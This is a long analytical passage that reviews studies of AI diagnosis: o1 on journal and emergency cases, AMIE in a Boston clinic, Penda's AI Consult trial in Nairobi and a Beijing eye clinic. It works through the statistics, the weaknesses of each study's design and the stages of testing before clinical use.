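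Something similar happened when o1-preview had to choose the next tests for the journal cases. The graders thought it picked the right test in 87.5% of them. For a patient with Crohn's disease, it listed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful", the middle of three grades. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur acknowledges that a model might get the diagnosis right and also suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. A checklist score doesn't reflect this problem unless needless tests lose points.

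Long answers are unlikely to explain the whole lead, though. GPT-4 isn't known for brevity either, and it scored 42% on the same checklist.

### How much the leakage check can exclude

The main training data for o1-preview ended in October 2023, so it could have included most of the 143 conferences. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared the model's accuracy on cases from before and after that date. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after (p = 0.59). If the date made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in more than half of such comparisons.

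The percentages imply 87 correct out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones. That is enough to work out how large a leakage effect the check could have missed:

difference = 79.8 − 73.5 = 6.3 points

standard error = √(0.798 × 0.202 / 109 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 34) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points

95% interval = 6.3 ± 1.96 × 8.5 ≈ −10 to +23 points

So the data are compatible with the model doing anywhere from 10 points worse to 23 points better on the older cases. If it did 23 points better because of leakage, the overall score of 78.3% would be about 17 points too high, since three-quarters of the cases are older.

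With only 34 newer cases, the contamination check would probably have found "no significant difference" even if leakage had added ten points. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, is therefore too generous when he comments in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the result suggests contamination is unlikely, though he adds that it cannot rule it out. To detect a true gap of six points reliably, the team would need about 700 cases from each period, and the journal took roughly a year to publish the 34.

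The six unpublished vignettes are better evidence on this point. They come from a 1994 study of four diagnostic computer programs, and researchers have kept them out of print to keep them useful as a test. o1-preview can't have read them in a journal, and its median score was 97%, so a model can evidently score high on a written case it hasn't seen before. But there are only six vignettes, and they are easier than the conference cases, so they can't show how much of the 78.3% came from memory.

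allenlimd uses the same vignettes against the model, counting them among the tests on which its advantage over doctors was "small or absent" because the difference was not statistically significant. But the estimated advantage over doctors with ordinary resources was 20 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. That isn't a small advantage. It is a very uncertain one, and reading it as no advantage repeats the mistake of reading the leakage check as no leakage.

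### Seventy-six emergency patients

For the sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients from two weeks of cases in Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department. The preprint covers 79 of them and the *Science* article covers 76, with very similar results. The researchers took text from each patient's record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how soon the patient needs to see a doctor; the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission to a medical ward or intensive care unit.

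At each moment, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two experienced internists separately wrote a differential. Because models and people format their lists differently, another language model spelled out the abbreviations and put every list in the same form, with no more than five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error. Two other internists then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They also had to guess whether each list came from a person or a machine, and each answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists.

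A list was successful if it included the final diagnosis or something very close to it, in any position.

| Moment in care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is a much stronger comparison than those on the written cases, since the doctors and the model worked on the same patients for the same graders. It is also small. At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients, and the uncertainty around that figure is:

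67.1% ± 1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329 / 76) ≈ 57% to 78%

The first doctor's 55.3% is just below this range, but that isn't enough to show that o1 was better. Because both had the same patients, the comparison depends on how many patients each diagnosed correctly that the other missed. o1 was ahead by nine patients. If it diagnosed nine that the doctor missed, and the doctor diagnosed none that it missed, the lead would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). If o1 diagnosed 15 that the doctor missed, and the doctor diagnosed 6 that o1 missed, the lead would still be nine patients, but p would be 0.08.

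By the time patients were admitted, o1 was only two patients ahead of the first doctor, who was seven ahead of the second. The two doctors differed so much that a different pair could easily have changed the result, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how o1 compares with internists in general.

### The treating doctors' conclusions

The model and the doctors both gave second opinions on patients whom other people had already assessed. The text from triage included the nurse's note, the main complaint, the vital signs, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. The text from the second moment included the emergency doctor's examination and reasoning, laboratory results and scan reports. The text from admission included the admitting doctors' "assessment and plan", the part of a note where doctors write what they think is wrong and what they plan to do about it.

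Brodeur and colleagues left doctors' conclusions in the records, so a test-taker could simply copy a diagnosis. For example, an admitting doctor might write that a patient who is short of breath probably has pneumonia, and a test-taker who lists "pneumonia" will succeed if that doctor was right. Hager and colleagues blanked out the disease names in MIMIC-CDM to prevent this. Leaving the conclusions in makes sense for a test of second opinions, since a doctor giving one would normally read the first.

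The comparison is therefore fairer than the absolute scores. All the contestants read the same conclusions, so the text gave none of them an advantage. But the 81.6% at admission doesn't mean that o1 could diagnose four out of five such patients without the treating doctors' help.

The absolute scores would be easier to interpret if the graders also applied the Bond score to the presumptive diagnoses and the admitting doctors' assessments, which are already in the data. If those assessments scored about 80%, o1 would have added almost nothing at admission, but if they scored 60%, it would have caught many mistakes.

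The model does seem to catch some diagnoses that doctors miss. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested this as the explanation. One case can't show how often this happens, but the baseline could.

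The conclusions in the notes may also help to explain why o1's lead was smaller at admission, since everybody's lists may have become more alike once they had all read the same assessment. Removing the assessments from the text would test this. Another explanation, from allenlimd, is that the model has an edge when information is scarce and loses it as information accumulates. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in youcanknowthings' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that admission is the stage at which internists normally work, so these two doctors were doing familiar work. Adding emergency doctors would test that explanation. Some of the change may also be chance, since o1's lead fell by seven patients over the first doctor and by four over the second.

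### Who was in the sample, and who set the answers

The sample included only patients whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. Even the triage scores apply only to this group, which nobody could have identified for certain at triage. The sample leaves out everyone who went home with a virus, a strained muscle or no clear diagnosis, and everyone who went straight to surgery. Like Microsoft's test on journal cases, the experiment therefore can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm.

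In the Science Media Centre collection, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticizes the lack of any analysis of the patients o1 got wrong. They might be mostly old, or speak little English, or have unusual symptoms. This is a fair concern, but 76 patients were too few to settle it. o1 got 25 of them wrong at triage, and dividing those by age, language and type of symptom would leave only a handful in each group.

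According to the preprint, the two graders also determined the correct diagnoses, although Panthagani writes that a different physician did. Each grader read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and recorded a final diagnosis, and the two then resolved disagreements in person. Using follow-up visits makes these reference diagnoses better than the discharge codes behind many other tests. But if the graders misunderstood a patient, the same misunderstanding would affect both the reference diagnosis and their judgment of which lists came close to it, and blinding would not prevent this.

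The graders also relied partly on the treating doctors' notes, which those being tested had read too. A list of diagnoses could therefore match the reference diagnosis because both repeated a treating doctor's mistake. A separate panel could have set the reference diagnoses for the 76 patients with a reasonable amount of extra work.

### Listing diagnoses and treating patients

The study did not compare AI with emergency doctors, although some news outlets reported that AI had beaten them. After Panthagani pointed this out, NPR corrected its headline and TechCrunch changed its own.

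Panthagani's more basic objection is that emergency doctors use triage to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them, not to guess the final diagnosis. An emergency doctor limited to five possibilities for chest pain will include a heart attack and may leave out heartburn, although heartburn is more common. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list counts as a failure under the Bond score, even though the doctor did the job properly. The effect is probably smaller in this sample than it would be in a whole emergency department, because most people with heartburn aren't admitted to hospital. Panthagani would rather measure how often a system misses a deadly condition.

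One of the experiments on written cases measured how many of the diagnoses that nobody should miss at triage were listed. Of the study's measures, this is the closest to what emergency doctors need. Doctors in an earlier study had agreed on these diagnoses for 18 of the 20 virtual patients. The median share that o1-preview listed was 92%, which was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. With only 18 cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

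Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, says in the Science Media Centre collection that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. Harrison thinks such systems are starting to look useful for second opinions, and wants studies of whether they help staff make better decisions, reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Carneiro adds that o1 did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

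Brodeur and colleagues mostly agree. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The model also worked from text alone. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, says in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that doctors also have to listen to the patient and look at X-rays and heart tracings. The two internists couldn't do these things either, so the experiment took away more of what they normally use than of what the model normally uses.

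### Cleaned-up cases and messy records

The study's scores, 78.3% on the conferences and 67.1% to 81.6% on the emergency patients, do not show how much difference it makes whether a case is published or real, because almost everything else differed too. The conferences describe much rarer diseases, and the list of diagnoses could be any length. For the emergency patients, the list had at most five entries, a very close diagnosis counted as correct, and the text often included a colleague's opinion. The study also used o1-preview for the conferences and o1 for the emergency records.

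The researchers themselves warn against relying on published cases. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, lists as a limitation of existing benchmarks that clinicians have carefully selected and cleaned up the cases, and that many of the questions were originally meant for teaching. Scores on them may therefore overstate how well a model would handle the messy data of ordinary care. Manrai describes the conferences as full of "arcane or distracting matter", which suggests that they are not very tidy, but an editor still chose which distractions to keep.

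The emergency experiment was meant to address this problem. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the team presented each case exactly as it appeared in the hospital's system, without cleaning up the records. Adam Rodman, another senior researcher, told Narang the basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance holds with real clinical data and is not just a product of vignettes.

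The results support that claim for notes of this kind. The notes kept the staff's original wording, including any abbreviations and omissions. But the researchers chose which parts of the record to include, and an emergency doctor's note is already fairly orderly because someone has questioned the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down in a standard order. Rodman made a similar point to Narang, saying that the models are very good at combining information a physician has selected, but not at gathering it, such as by examining the patient or phoning other people. He also told Michigan Public that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

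All 76 patients came from one academic hospital in Boston. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London praises the study's methods but doubts that results from Boston reveal much about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal leads a project to build a British and European medical model, so he has a stake in the question, but his objection applies to any test at a single hospital.

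### From "superhuman" to "most benchmarks"

The preprint had "superhuman" in its title and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but its results did not support this. The model's lead over doctors was not statistically significant on the unpublished vignettes or on the diagnoses that nobody should miss. On the urine test question, its estimate after a positive result was worse than the practitioners'.

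The *Science* article has the plainer title *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. It concludes that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI outperforms human physicians on emergency diagnoses*. This claim is easier to defend because it is about tests rather than doctors, and "most" allows for the exceptions. Both versions call for prospective trials.

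## From records to patients: AMIE in a Boston clinic and AI Consult in Nairobi

An exam question, a journal case or a hospital record gives a model information that someone has already collected from the patient and written down. Even the simulated patients in SDBench and MIRA answered from a finished text. In real use, a person decides what to tell the model, and then that person or a clinician decides what to do about its reply. Either step can go wrong even if the model's medical knowledge is sound.

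### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured how much can be lost in these two steps. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each person had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

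| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

People often left out details that mattered. For example, someone whose scenario describes a sudden, severe headache might type only "bad headache", leaving out the suddenness that would make a doctor think of bleeding around the brain. People also did not always take up the model's correct suggestions.

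Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with language models playing the patients. Neither these simulations nor exam-style questions predicted how badly real users would do. This is a problem for every test in which one model interviews another, because simulated patients tend to answer clearly and completely.

The participants were not ill, and they knew only what was in the scenario. A person in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to. The three models are also old. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, concludes that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. That advice is sensible for the models in the experiment, which gave people no advantage over their usual sources. It may not hold for a system that leads the conversation and asks for missing details.

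### A hundred patients in Boston

Google built such a system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). It interviews the patient by text and keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of what it still needs to ask. Google first tested it on actors trained to play patients, as Peabody and colleagues had tested doctors. AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors in those studies, but the doctors had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients.

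Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Microsoft is also preparing a patient study. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the conversation, AMIE listed diagnoses they might want to discuss with their doctor.

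A doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop it if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed, was at risk from something in the conversation, or asked to stop. Afterwards, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three internists read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis.

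The supervising doctors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments, and AMIE had listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of them (90%). That diagnosis was among AMIE's first three for 73 patients and first for 55.

Eight other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and better value for money (p = 0.004). AMIE had no access to the patient's record and could not examine anyone, so it had more possibilities to rule out and more reason to suggest tests.

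The blinding only partly worked. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Raters' views about AI could therefore have affected some of the scores.

### AMIE's part in the answer key

A less obvious weakness of the 90% figure is that many of the clinicians who wrote the charts had seen AMIE's output, though the internists who set the final diagnoses had not. In 44 of the 60 surveys they returned about the visits, clinicians said they had read the AMIE material. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

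Suppose AMIE suggests sinusitis to a patient with a headache, and the clinician reads this, agrees and writes it down. If the headache goes away and nobody does a test, the internists will probably record sinusitis too. AMIE is then marked correct against a diagnosis that it influenced.

Clinicians made the final diagnosis without a diagnostic test for 52 of the 98 patients. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test confirmed. AMIE's list may have influenced the diagnoses clinicians recorded, or illnesses diagnosed without a test may be easier to identify. Accuracy was high in both groups, so AMIE's influence can't explain most of its score. A future study could avoid the problem by having clinicians record a diagnosis before opening AMIE's list.

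### What a study without a control group can show

Brodeur and colleagues ran a single-arm feasibility study, in which every patient gets the new treatment. This design can show whether the system works in a real clinic at all and which practical problems come up. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Of the other 14, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, the system failed for five, and two turned out to be ineligible.

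Those two patients had booked under one complaint but wanted to talk about something else, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A benchmark built from the booking records would have tested the wrong problem.

The AMIE study had only one arm, so it cannot show that patients benefited. Clinicians found the summaries helpful for preparing in 75% of the 44 cases, but the study did not compare these patients' visits or recovery with those of similar patients seen without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that without a comparison group the study supports no quantitative claims about efficacy.

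The patients were also a selected group. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits in the study period, but Brodeur and colleagues left out people who needed emergency care, were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their main language. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or more.

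The exclusion of emergencies matters most for safety. Clinic staff had already removed patients who needed to go to hospital immediately, and recognizing those patients is perhaps the most important thing such a system has to do.

Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in the earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors are poor judges of these qualities because they have no private information at stake.

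### How much zero out of 100 can exclude

When a harmful event has a probability *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Zero events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At a rate of 3%, about 44 of the practice's 1,452 urgent visits would have involved a conversation that a doctor needed to stop. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without an event.

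The 100 patients did not all talk to the same system. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become too slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. For each version on its own, zero events in 50 patients leaves an upper limit of about 6%, higher than for all 100 patients combined.

In three conversations, the supervising doctor stepped in with a remark but did not stop the conversation. One checked for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as a future one. Counting these remarks gives an intervention rate of 3%, with an interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The interventions were minor, but they depended on live supervision that few clinics could afford.

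### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool checks the officer's work without talking to patients. It runs inside the record system and sends the visit notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis.

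The reply is a colored signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red means there is a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes the decision. The signal might be red because a child's temperature is missing or an antibiotic is unnecessary.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult in 15 of its clinics, with funding from OpenAI. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each clinic, so a patient's group depended on which officer they saw. The comparison covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025, handled by 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it.

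A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers the main period, from March 1. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which was 18 for diagnosis.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
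| History or examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These effects are large for a tool that only comments on notes. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they disagreed about visits in both groups, and random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

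### Better notes or better care

The doctors on the panel could judge only what the officers had written. The tool prompted officers for missing details, and by the end, those who had it wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If an officer without the tool asked about vomiting but didn't write it down, the panel would see an incomplete history. Peabody and colleagues had found the same kind of gap between charts and care. A tool that improved only record-keeping could therefore appear to have improved care.

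Errors of history and examination fell the most, and these are the errors most likely to fall simply because clinicians wrote fuller notes. Fuller notes are a weaker explanation for the fall in treatment errors, because a prescription is in the record whether or not the notes are thorough. So the 2025 results probably reflect both better notes and better care.

Language models that rated the same kind of notes found a larger reduction in treatment errors, which was 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues warn that the reduction may be larger because the officers had already revised their notes to address a language model's feedback.

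The patients' own reports showed little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients did not answer. Such reports are also an imperfect measure of care, since many people who want an antibiotic are satisfied when they get one. Patients who, in the raters' judgment, got the wrong medicine from an officer were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who got only appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%).

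### The randomized trial

Four days after that comparison ended, a second team that included three of the same researchers began a trial to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family doctors judged the reported events.

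Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group, even though that group's raw failure rate was slightly higher.

The likely reason is that the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

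| | Clinic with milder illness | Clinic with sicker patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with the tool | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |
| Failures without it | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Here the tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, but its overall result looks slightly worse because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because the tool could have led to anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

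The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, since Agweyu and colleagues had planned for failures to fall by half, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with the same design would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting it. The result therefore doesn't establish whether AI Consult works.

The trial could also have missed a benefit for two other reasons. First, some officers in the control group had probably used the tool during the earlier rollout and learned from it. The share of AI-group visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during that rollout, which suggests officers remembered the advice. Second, some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping to catch a probable defect, which a specialist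 then confirmed. If that child had gone home and remained stable for 14 days, the trial would have recorded no failure.

### Advice that officers did not follow

The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is more favorable than the trial's main result. Experts rated the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, higher in the AI group, but the researchers did not see this improvement in the decisions they could count. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often officers started treatment for high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few patients, so they do not rule out a modest improvement, but the evidence for better notes is much stronger than the evidence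 for better decisions.

The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the 2025 rollout, Penda had coached the officers and shown them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The trial added no such incentives. A more accurate model would not have helped much with the warnings that officers ignored.

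The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group. With so few events, the trial could easily have missed a small difference between the groups, and Agweyu and colleagues say it does not establish that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. These figures don't include the cost of building and maintaining the software, but a small clinical benefit could be worth having at that price.

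Trials of other systems have found clearer gains, though mostly in outcomes other than health. A 2026 randomized trial by Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot that took patients' histories before specialist appointments. According to Brodeur and colleagues, consultations became more efficient and patients felt that their care was better coordinated. In another randomized trial, ophthalmologists made the correct diagnosis more often with an AI assistant (92% against 75%), and their patients were more likely to act on advice to see a specialist (34% against 20%). Following a referral is closer to a health outcome than a well-written note is, but it does not show that patients' eyesight improved.

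### An accurate system that few people used

A score on stored cases does not show whether clinicians will use the system. Staff at a Tsinghua University eye clinic in Beijing mostly did not use theirs. The AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC) has used AI in its consultations since November 2025, with ophthalmologists still in charge. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) describes five kinds of AI agent, which take histories, prioritize examinations, help with diagnosis, support treatment decisions and follow up patients.

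Nield (2026), in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, reports that the first problem was the training images, nearly 27,000 of uneven quality, which had produced poor results. Adding 1,426 good images labeled by experts raised the system's AUROC above 0.93. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the system would score a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 93% of the time, not that 93% of its diagnoses were right.

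After five months, staff used the AI in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations (3.8%). The team reduced the clicks and typing it required, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 (23%). Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the simpler design. Low use limits how much a tool can help. If a tool halved missed diagnoses when used, but staff used it for only 3.8% of typical patients, it would prevent about 2% of the clinic's missed diagnoses.

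Speed was also a problem in Nairobi and Boston. AI Consult had worked in testing, but once many officers used it at the same time, its replies arrived too late to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching officers at work, then rebuilt the software so that replies took under three seconds on average. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models partly for its speed. A benchmark with no time limit could favor a model that is too slow for a clinic.

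### Four stages of testing

Problems like these are a reason to move testing toward patients in stages, so that each stage reveals a few more things that can go wrong.

| Stage | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The model answers stored cases | Whether it works with today's patients and software |
| Silent running | The model reads live records, but staff do not see its answers | How staff and patients would react |
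| Supervised use | A few people use it, with close checks for harm | Whether they do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides who gets the tool | Whether the result holds elsewhere, later or with another model |

Penda followed roughly this path, although not in strict order. It reviewed 100 early outputs and found none unsafe, then tested a redesigned version before giving it to half of the officers. For the other half, the tool ran in the background without showing its warnings. Eventually, about 20% of visits ended with an unresolved red signal when officers could see the warnings, compared with about 40% when they could not.

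Hiding the model's warnings from clinicians raises an ethical problem when the warnings are right. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the silent group, and the hidden warnings had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. Nobody knew beforehand whether the warnings would do more good than harm, which is the usual justification for withholding them. But someone could at least monitor silent warnings for the most dangerous cases.

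Three reporting guidelines cover different stages of this testing. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for studies that develop or evaluate language models. Its checklist includes the exact model and version, the prompts, the source and dates of the data, and how people scored the answers. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small studies in live care. Its checklist includes who used the system and with what training, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, including the version tested, how staff handled missing or poor data, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors.

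Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM for the AMIE study and disclosed the change of model, a detail also covered by DECIDE-AI. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and reported the release of GPT-4o they used and its settings. Their review of 1,000 warnings shows where the advice was wrong. Reporting these details doesn't make a study larger or its comparison fairer, but readers need them to notice such problems.

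### Slow trials and fast models

The Harvard emergency study ended with a call for prospective trials. One objection to such trials is that models change every few months, so the results may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Agweyu and colleagues partly accept this and describe their result as a benchmark for one moment. They tested GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and the journal published the result in late June 2026.

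But enrollment took up only 12 weeks of that delay, and the analysis, writing and peer review took the other 11 months. The team could have released the main result much sooner as a preprint.

Much of what the trial measured will also be relevant to models that replace GPT-4o. A newer model might give good advice in more than 92% of red warnings, but there is far more room to increase the share of good advice that officers follow. Whether they read a warning depends on its timing, its wording, how many false warnings they have already seen and whether anyone has explained why it matters. A clinic can still use what it learns about these factors when it replaces the model.

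The replacement still needs checking, because a stronger model can introduce a new kind of error. A clinic could run it on stored cases, then on live ones without showing officers its advice, and look closely at the patients for whom that advice differs from the old model's. This would take weeks and would catch a model that misses more emergencies. Finding out whether longer or more confident explanations lead officers to trust the model too much requires having them use it.

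A health service could instead keep randomizing, with half of its officers using the current version of the tool and half using the new one, and each patient's record showing which version was used. Penda's software can already switch the tool on for some officers and off for others. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations made for the trial. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so this would take about three months if patients agreed to take part and the clinics could find out what happened to them afterwards.
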